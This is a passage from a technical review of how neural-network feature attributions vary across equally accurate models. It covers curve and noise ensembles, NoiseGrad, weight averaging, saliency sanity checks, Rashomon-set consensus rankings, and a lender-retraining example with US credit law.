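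The other two agreement measures mostly follow the same pattern. For SmoothGrad on HELOC, average sign agreement among the top five features was 0.65 for single networks, 0.81 for plain ensembles, 0.86 with curves, 0.87 with noise and 0.90 with both. On the strictest measure, which requires all 23 features to keep the same sign, agreement rose from 0.01 for single networks to 0.26 for the combined method, so at least one feature still changed sign in 74% of comparisons.

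The combined method requires training far fewer separate networks than plain ensembles do. With input gradients on HELOC, plain ensembles needed 12 networks to reach a signed-set agreement of about 40%, while the combined method needed two. On Adult, reaching 60% took 20 and four networks, respectively. Plain ensembles can also reach high agreement if they are large enough. On Give Me Some Credit, the median agreement rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20.

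These gains came with little or no loss of accuracy. Ley and colleagues chose the noise level so that test accuracy fell by at most 1%, and their ensembles were mostly as accurate as plain ones.

### What the curve ensembles reveal about attribution paths

Ley and colleagues report no attributions by position t, either in the main text or in the appendices. High agreement between ensembles does not show that attributions are stable along the curves. Suppose the attributions for some input are (2, 2) everywhere on one curve and

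A(t) = (2 + 5 sin 2πt, 2 − 5 sin 2πt)

on another. Both average to (2, 2), so ensembles from the two curves would agree perfectly. But the first attribution path has length 0 and the second has length 28.3.

Their results do contain indirect evidence about shape, however. For input gradients and SmoothGrad, the attributions of an ensemble that averages outputs along a curve approach

∫₀¹ A(t) dt = ½[A(0) + A(1)] + ∫₀¹ D(t) dt,

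where D(t) is the departure of A(t) from the straight interpolation between its ends. If every attribution path were a straight interpolation, D would be zero and the curve ensemble would give the same explanation as a plain ensemble of the two ends. Adding more networks from the curve would not help. The SmoothGrad results improved on all five datasets, which suggests that attributions on these curves do depart from the straight interpolation, and that the departures bring explanations from different pairs of networks closer together.

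This could happen in two ways. The attributions in the middle of a curve might drift towards ones that many networks share. Or they might fluctuate over short distances as ReLU units switch on and off, and averaging would remove the fluctuations present at the two ends. Averaging over weights with noise added around the original networks also removes such fluctuations, and on three of the five datasets it improved SmoothGrad agreement about as much as averaging along the curves did. On HELOC and Default Credit, combining the two methods helped noticeably more than either one alone, so short-range fluctuations are probably not the only cause.

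Ley and colleagues' training method complicates this reading. They trained both ends and the middle point of each curve together from scratch, rather than connecting finished networks, and measured the loss at a random t for each batch. The chain rule multiplies the gradient that reaches the first end by (1 − t)², which averages one third, so the ends received a different training signal from ordinary networks. The ends' attributions may have become more alike for this reason, even if the attribution paths between them were straight.

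Two checks make this less likely. On Default Credit, a jointly trained end was close to the ordinary network that started from the same initial weights, and the ends of different curves were as far apart as ordinary networks are. This check compared only weights, though, and small weight changes can alter attributions. Ley and colleagues also tried the standard method with fixed ends and report similar improvements, but give no numbers.

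Plotting A(t) for these curves would settle the matter cheaply, because the networks are small.

### Noise around one solution

The noise ensembles cover a much smaller region. When Ley and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time in 24 networks per dataset, noise in the first layer helped most. On HELOC, averaging over 20 copies with noise in the first layer's biases raised the sign agreement of the top five gradient features from about 0.62 to 0.74, with almost no change in accuracy. Noise in deeper layers brought no improvement on most datasets. Agreement sometimes kept rising at noise levels that reduced accuracy, so high agreement alone is not a good reason to add more noise.

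A network with one hidden ReLU layer shows how this works. Let zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ be the value that enters unit i, and let vᵢ be the unit's outgoing weight. The unit contributes vᵢwᵢ to the input gradient if zᵢ is positive and nothing otherwise. With noise of standard deviation σ on the bias, its average contribution becomes

vᵢ · wᵢ · Φ(zᵢ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The jump at zᵢ = 0 has turned into a gradual change. SmoothGrad with input noise of standard deviation s gives the same formula with s‖wᵢ‖ in place of σ. In such a network, bias noise and SmoothGrad are therefore equivalent if each unit's noise is scaled to the length of its weight vector.

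Noise on the incoming weights has another effect. It replaces σ with σ‖x‖ in the formula and adds the term

vᵢ · σ · φ(zᵢ/(σ‖x‖)) · x/‖x‖,

where φ is the standard normal density. This term points along the input itself, whatever the network has learned. For w = (1, −1), v = 1, x = (1, 1) and no bias, noise with σ = 0.5 on the bias gives an average gradient of (0.5, −0.5), while the same noise on the weights gives (0.64, −0.36). Ley and colleagues put noise on the first-layer weights for three of their datasets, including HELOC, so the noise itself may have contributed some of the agreement between ensembles. It can't explain the improvement from bias noise.

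The 23 HELOC features have unit variance, so ‖x‖ is typically about 4.8, and weight noise of 0.2 changes the value entering a unit by about 1. SmoothGrad's input noise of 0.1 changes it that much only if the unit's weight vector has a length of about 10. This may be why weight noise still improved agreement so much when the attribution method was already SmoothGrad.

*NoiseGrad* applies the same idea to images, with a different aim. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, wanted attribution maps that identify the relevant parts of an image better. Their method multiplies each weight of a trained network by a random factor close to 1 and averages the attributions of M such copies:

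a_NG(x) = (1/M) · Σᵢ a(x; θ·ηᵢ), with factors ηᵢ drawn from N(1, σ²).

Multiplicative noise scales with each weight, so two copies of a network that differ only by the rescaling of ReLU units have the same distribution of noisy functions. Additive noise of a fixed size would disturb the two copies differently, and could give different explanations for the same function.

To choose σ, Bykov and colleagues increase the noise until the network has lost about 5% of its advantage over random guessing:

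1 − (accuracy with noise − chance accuracy) / (accuracy without noise − chance accuracy) ≈ 0.05.

NoiseGrad averages attribution maps over copies of a network with noise added to their weights. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, it adds enough noise to lower accuracy to 86%. The rationale is that some noisy copies should have a decision boundary close to the input, where the gradient is most informative. In the NoiseGrad paper's tests, the quality of the maps rose up to about this noise level and fell beyond it. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input, with roughly half the usual amount of each.

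The test images were handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so the correct location of the evidence was known. The table gives average scores over 256 images for a small ResNet, with input gradients as the underlying method. Localisation is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lie in the box around the digit. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions of sets of pixels and the drop in the output when those pixels turn black. Lower max-sensitivity means that the attributions change less when the input changes slightly. Sparseness is higher when a few pixels receive most of the total score.

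| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Max-sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

NoiseGrad's largest advantage over SmoothGrad is in max-sensitivity, which it reduces by more than half. The gains in localisation and faithfulness are small. None of the four scores compares separately trained networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether NoiseGrad reduces the difference in attributions between the networks at the two ends of a path.

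A later evaluation, *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), was less favourable. It compared several attribution methods on networks trained to recognise the decade of a global temperature map. NoiseGrad and FusionGrad were about as robust to input changes as integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, but they were less faithful and their maps were more complex. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad had the same weaknesses. The two studies are compatible, because weight noise may improve the gradient without making it as faithful as methods that also take the input values into account.

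*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) derives SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad from one general smoothing formula. They differ only in whether they apply noise to the input, the weights or both.

### Reporting the spread as well as the average

An average doesn't show how much the individual attributions differ. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) keep this information in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*. Their network identifies disturbances in the voltage of a power grid, such as brief drops. They use the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights based on the curvature of the loss. Weights sampled from this distribution vary widely in directions where the loss is flat and only slightly where it is steep, so the method explores directions in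 which attributions can change without raising the loss much.

For each sampled network, the researchers replace one cycle of the voltage signal at a time with zeros and record the change in the output. Percentiles of the resulting occlusion scores show which parts of the signal matter in nearly all the networks and which matter in only a few. The spread of the scores grew when the researchers added measurement noise to the signal. For voltage rises and short oscillations, low percentiles placed more of the total score within the disturbance than ordinary occlusion did, but covered less of its duration. Sampling only the last layer's weights reduced the computing time to about that of ordinary occlusion.

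Some researchers also interpret the variance of a feature's attributions across an ensemble as that feature's contribution to the prediction's uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) notes that this requires an attribution method that is linear in the prediction and whose scores satisfy conservation properties. Even then, the variances can mislead because they leave out the covariances between different features' attributions. In the earlier example with two copies of an applicant's income, the two scores vary widely along the weight path but always in opposite directions, so the prediction stays constant.

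For text, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) measures how much explanations vary across retrained language models by correlating each model's explanation with the average of the others'. On a simple task that depends on a single word, the explanations were almost identical across models. Shuffling the words of each sentence made them slightly less stable. Apicella and colleagues recommend treating cases on which good models strongly disagree as uncertain, instead of presenting a single explanation without qualification.

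### Averaging weights during training

Ensembles need many networks for every explanation. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) produces only one. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Starting from a trained network, SGD continues with a high, constant learning rate, and the final weights are the average of those after each pass over the data:

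θ_SWA = (1/T) · Σᵢ θᵢ.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, adapted this to make explanations more consistent between seeds. Their version, aggressive SWA, starts at the beginning of training and updates a running average after every batch:

θ̄ ← θ̄ + (θ − θ̄)/(k + 1),

where k is the number of batches so far. At the end of each pass over the data, the algorithm replaces the current weights with the average and continues training from there. A variant updates the average only after unusually large weight changes.

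They trained text classifiers with ten seeds each. The classifiers have an attention layer, which assigns every word a weight, and people often read these weights as an explanation. With ordinary training, about 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Aggressive SWA and its variant made attention weights, input gradients and LIME explanations more consistent. They measured disagreement in attention by relative entropy, Σ p·log(p/q), where p and q are the attention weights from two seeds. In one example, averaging reduced it by about 60%.

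Relative entropy can also fall close to zero because both networks spread their attention almost evenly over all words, without either singling out any evidence. The running average includes weights from the start of training, so it could plausibly make attention more even. However, the overlap between the networks' top 20% of words also improved, which more even attention would not explain.

The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds also fell, by 72% on average and from 0.79 to 0.25 percentage points for the convolutional classifier of film reviews. Average accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The largest drop was from 87.4% to 85.9%, for a convolutional network that detects diabetes from medical notes. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) found that a similar technique, which gives recent weights more influence, makes the predictions of image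 classifiers more consistent between training runs.

Maddox and colleagues use the same training run to average outputs instead. Their method, SWAG, records how the weights vary around θ_SWA, fits a normal distribution to the weights, samples new networks from it and averages their predicted probabilities. Averaging these networks' attributions would explain the ensemble, while the attributions at θ_SWA explain a single network.

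Weight averaging might also reduce the computation needed for the ensembles of Ley and colleagues. Ten trained networks with 50 noisy copies each require attributions from 500 networks, or the equivalent computation, for every input. Ley and colleagues suggest merging them into one network, either by averaging the weights or by distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the ensemble's outputs. Independently trained networks would need permutation alignment before averaging, and the merged network could still rank the features differently from the ensemble, as in the example of two small networks at the start of this section. Distillation would match the ensemble's outputs on the training data, but the gradients could still differ, as they can for any two networks that agree on the data.

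## What changing attributions imply about the reliability of explanations

If attributions change along a path between equally accurate networks, it is tempting to conclude that explanations can't be trusted. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The attributions for a fixed input change along the path.
2. All networks on the path predict equally well.
3. Therefore, the attributions of any one network can't show which features the task requires.

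The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the task requires a feature only if every accurate model relies on it. Given this premise, a single accurate model that ignores a feature shows that the task doesn't require it. In the example with two copies of an applicant's income, the model at t = 0.1 has weights (2, 0). It ignores the tax office's figure and fits the data as well as the original model, which has weights (1, 1).

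When attributions change along a path between accurate networks, one network's attributions can't show which features the task requires. If the attributions are correct, accurate networks rely on different features. If they are incorrect, they don't even show which features their own network relies on. Agreement along a path is much weaker evidence about what the task requires, because accurate networks elsewhere may ignore a feature that every network on the path uses.

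An attribution that changes along a path can still be a reliable description of each network on it. On the straight path from weights (2, 0) to (0, 2), the input gradient changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and is correct at every point. A method that returned (1, 1) throughout would be stable but correct only at the midpoint.

### Explaining a model and explaining the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes these two aims using two kinds of Shapley values. Interventional values fill in missing features without regard to the known ones, while observational values fill them in realistically given the known ones. Interventional values were the better guide to changing the model's prediction for loan applicants, who want to know why a model refused them. In a biological dataset, where the aim was to find the true causes of an outcome, observational values found more of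 them when the model used only a few features. Interventional values also did better there when the model spread its weight over correlated features.

Even observational values describe the data only if the model is good enough. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows that they converge to an explanation of how the features relate to the labels as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. In that limit, all the networks on a path would make the same predictions on realistic inputs. Black, Raghavan and Barocas prove in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that models must become alike as they approach the best possible predictor. But they argue that real models are far from this limit, and that more flexible models can differ more even as their accuracy improves.

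Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to learn how people judge whether images look authentic. Several of their networks reached about 80% of the accuracy that the noise in the ratings allows, but the VGG networks did so mainly by tracking image quality. Because of this and the weak agreement between architectures, they concluded that the networks' attributions are weak evidence about how people make these judgements.

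### Telling a real change from an artefact

Claims about one network depend on whether its attributions changed because its computation changed. The most direct test is to change the feature and compare how the output responds at the two points on the path. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by such interventions, requiring that the scores predict the effects of a chosen set of them within some tolerance and that the model's training covered inputs altered in the same way.

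The table applies this test to three examples from earlier sections.

| Path | Change in gradient | Effect of an intervention | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of income, t = 0 to 1 | 1 to 11 for the form's figure | Raising only the form's figure by 10,000 dollars adds 1 to the score at t = 0 and 11 at t = 1 | Real |
| Same function added to both logits, t = 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 for debt | Raising debt by 10,000 dollars lowers the approval probability by 0.15 at both points | Artefact |
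| One switching unit, t = 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to −0.8 for x₂ | Setting x₂ to zero raises the output by 1 at t = 0.2 and by 0.8 at t = 0.3 | Depends on the intervention |

In the last row, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of tiny changes in x₂ at both points, but not the effect of removing x₂. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes this mismatch as a general weakness of gradients. Removal has a different weakness, since it can create unrealistic inputs.

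The change in the first row appears only for applicants whose two income figures disagree, so detecting it requires comparing the networks' outputs on inputs unlike those in the data. If two networks give nearly the same outputs on those inputs too, removal-based scores barely change, and a large change in the gradient reflects only fine local detail.

The purpose of an explanation determines whether it should reflect the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Lin and colleagues call a method weakly implementation invariant if it gives equal attributions to models that agree on all possible inputs, and strongly implementation invariant if agreement on realistic inputs is enough. All removal-based methods have the weak property, and those that replace removed features with realistic values also have the strong one. Someone checking whether a forged income statement could fool the model needs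 a method without the strong property, because a forgery creates an unrealistic input in which the income figures disagree.

Another test uses only the order of the features. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) hides inputs in order of attributed importance and finds, across 30 time series, that the forecast deteriorates faster than under a random order. On a weight path, one could test both endpoint networks with the feature orders from each. If the change in order is real, each network's output should deteriorate faster under its own order than under the other network's. It is best to choose the test in advance, since *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently.

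### Objections to the argument

An accurate network that ignores a feature is a counterexample to the claim that accurate prediction on the data requires that feature, even if the network is in the middle of a path and training may never reach it. The case for excluding a model is stronger when the model is contrived. At t = 1, the income model has weights (11, −9), with a squared length of 202 compared with 2 at the start, so training with weight decay would favour the original. A researcher can reasonably exclude such models, but the claim then covers only accurate models with small weights.

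The ends of the path are often enough to make the point, because both are trained networks, and Woerl and colleagues found that the attributions of such networks can differ greatly. However, the objection holds against using a path to predict how much an explanation will change after the next retraining. That change can only be measured on retrained networks.

Networks with equal average accuracy can also make different predictions, which Black and colleagues call "predictive multiplicity". If one network approves an applicant and another refuses, their explanations should differ. Comparing only cases with the same predicted class, as Apicella and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Black and colleagues use "procedural multiplicity" for equally accurate models that work differently inside, even if they make the same predictions.

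In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter restriction for research on input changes: comparing only inputs that also have similar logits for the predicted class. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the altered copies of an image. Without the restriction, a robustness score would partly measure the network's weakness. The same restriction would work on a weight path, but it would not remove all disagreement. Brunet and colleagues found that differences in predictions are a poor guide to differences in explanations.

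Some changes affect only the scale of the attributions, so a list of the main reasons for a decision stays the same. With the two copies of income, more than the scale changes, because the second weight reverses sign along the path.

Averaging over many networks, as Ley and colleagues do, makes attributions more stable, but the average explains the ensemble. Suppose the deployed model's score is twice a loan applicant's savings, while an equally accurate model's score is twice the applicant's income. The average gradient is 1 for each feature, but more income would not raise the deployed model's score. The average therefore does not explain the lender's decisions unless the lender also makes them with the ensemble.

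### Maps that survive random weights

Stability alone does not make an attribution method reliable. An edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using a network, would be stable along every path. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular attribution maps look much like an edge detector's output, and tested whether the maps depend on the network's weights.

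*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. The paper compared the attribution map at each stage with the original, using rank correlation, structural similarity and a measure of edge directions. Randomising one layer at a time while keeping the others intact gave similar results. The 17 stages are like a coarse path from a trained network to a useless one, so the attributions ought to change.

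Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU, gave nearly the same maps throughout, as did its combination with Grad-CAM.

Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With a black reference image, integrated gradients multiply an averaged gradient by the pixel values, so black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that this multiplication carries the structure of the input into the map. An attribution path for such a method could therefore look stable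 just because the image stays the same, especially if the comparison ignores signs.

In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but their integrated gradients maps still showed the digits clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted the maps as explanations.

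### Disputes over the randomisation test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned how much a failed test proves. They noted that the digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it, and similar maps could be correct for both. They then designed tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, each image combined photographs of two objects, and only one object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for random networks, so it passed.

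Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that the test, done carefully, may be so easy that it cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

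Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test rewards noise. If two maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero, and the second factor of structural similarity becomes

c₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂),

which is close to zero when the variances are much larger than the constant c₂. A method that produced fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Input gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good results.

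Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If these layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layers above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNets, skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised some single layers of a ResNet-34, its logits remained clearly correlated with the originals. In a test that replaced image regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation was substantially more faithful than input gradients or integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of the ranking by randomisation.

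Researchers still use the test, with changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises the layers in the same way but leaves out structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting at least one randomisation check together with measures of faithfulness and stability. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a complementary test, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged by design and counts any change in the explanation as an error. Adding the same function to every logit would be such a test, and logit gradients would fail it.

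### Orderings that all good models share

When models disagree, one can report only what they agree on instead of averaging over them. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, consider the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given type with a training loss of at most ε. They keep a statement, such as "income has a positive attribution" or "income matters more than debt", only if it is true for every model in the set. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

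They illustrate this with five small networks trained on artificial data in which features x₁ and x₂ play symmetric roles. For one input, four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, and so did the average. The fifth network, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked x₁ above x₂. The consensus ranks both features above x₃ but does not rank them against each other. It drops x₄, which had no effect on the true output, because its attribution was positive in some networks and negative in others.

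For linear models with squared loss, no sampling of models is necessary. If ŵ is the best-fitting weight vector, L̂ is its loss and C is the matrix of average products xⱼxₖ over the data, then any weighted sum a·w ranges over

a·ŵ ± √(ε − L̂) · √(aᵀC⁻¹a)

within the set. Attributions are linear in the weights, so this gives their exact range.

The two copies of income show how much the consensus can leave out. Suppose the best weights are (1, 1), the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of 100 dollars, and ε allows the loss to rise by 0.01, which is an extra error of about 0.1 in scores of around 10. The weight of each copy can then be anywhere from about −9 to 11. Both signs therefore vary between models, and the consensus contains neither copy, although income is all that any of these models use. Treating the two figures as one feature solves the problem, because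 their combined weight stays close to 2. In an application to house prices, Laberge and colleagues kept only one feature from each strongly correlated pair.

They also measured this loss on census data, using random forests that predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They allowed an error rate of up to 17%, about 3 percentage points above the best. At this tolerance, the consensus kept 54% of the statements about signs and rankings that a single model would provide. A lower tolerance would keep more statements but exclude more models, and there is no settled rule for choosing the tolerance.

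The statements that remain can still be useful. Laberge and colleagues fitted their own models to COMPAS scores, which US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with a high score to a 54-year-old white man with a low one. The best-fitting model attributed part of the gap to race. Among all models with a loss within 2% of the minimum, some gave race an attribution of the opposite sign, but every model gave age the largest attribution. These results don't show how COMPAS itself works, because COMPAS uses 137 factors and the fitted models used seven.

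One exception among 1,000 models is enough to remove a statement. Laberge and colleagues defend this strictness partly because following the majority can produce contradictory statements. For example, if three models rank features as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

Their method doesn't yet cover neural networks, whose Rashomon sets may be too large to estimate. They suggest training a few networks that are as different as possible instead. Low-loss curves could supply more models with little extra compute. If a ranking reverses anywhere on such a curve, it can't belong to the consensus, but a ranking that holds on a few curves may still reverse elsewhere in the Rashomon set.

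### When a lender retrains its model

Suppose a lender scores applicants by income and length of credit history, both measured relative to the average applicant. The January model is 3·income + history. In July, the lender retrains with a new random seed and gets an equally accurate model, income + 3·history. The lender approves applicants who score −1 or higher, whichever model is in use. An applicant who is one unit below average on both features gets a score of −4 from both models.

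| Model | Income attribution | History attribution | Score after raising income by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −3 | −1 | −1, approved |
| July | −1 | −3 | −3, refused |

Both models refuse the applicant, but the main reason changes from income to credit history. Raising the applicant's income in each model confirms that both explanations are correct. An applicant who followed the January letter's advice and reapplied after July would still be refused.

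Black and colleagues examined US law on such cases in 2022. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act required lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, but not to justify how they made decisions unless someone claimed that their method put a protected group at a disadvantage.

In January, the lender can say that low income was the main reason its model refused the application. That statement remains true after July because it describes the January model. The lender cannot say that predicting default requires giving income the most weight, or that a higher income will secure approval from future models. It also cannot present the new reason as something it has learned about the applicant, because only the seed has changed.

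The applicant might also ask why the lender chose a model that makes approval harder. The lender can't cite accuracy, because both models are equally accurate. Black and colleagues recommend that lenders set and document further criteria, such as which features a model may use and how far its error rates may differ between groups. If several models meet the criteria, the lender can follow their majority vote or pick one at random. It could also favour models that rely on features people can change.

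This freedom is open to abuse. Black and colleagues cite an example from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* in which two credit models make the same predictions on all the data. The first model's explanations attribute its decisions to gender, while the second's attribute them to income and tax payments. A lender could choose the model with the more acceptable explanations and keep every discriminatory decision, so an audit must examine the decisions as well as the explanations.

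Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, 2024) warn that model updates can make applicants' efforts useless even when the data have not changed. They focus on hiring in Canada and argue that if this arbitrariness affects a protected group more, it could count as discrimination under Canadian law. They also note that training many models to measure the problem can be too expensive for large systems.

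Before switching in July, the lender in this example can use only the two models it already has, running both on recently refused applicants and counting how often the main reason changes. For this applicant, a letter saying that income and credit history both counted against the application, without ranking them, would have been true of both models. To keep its advice about income useful, the lender could promise to reassess the applicant with the January model for a fixed period.
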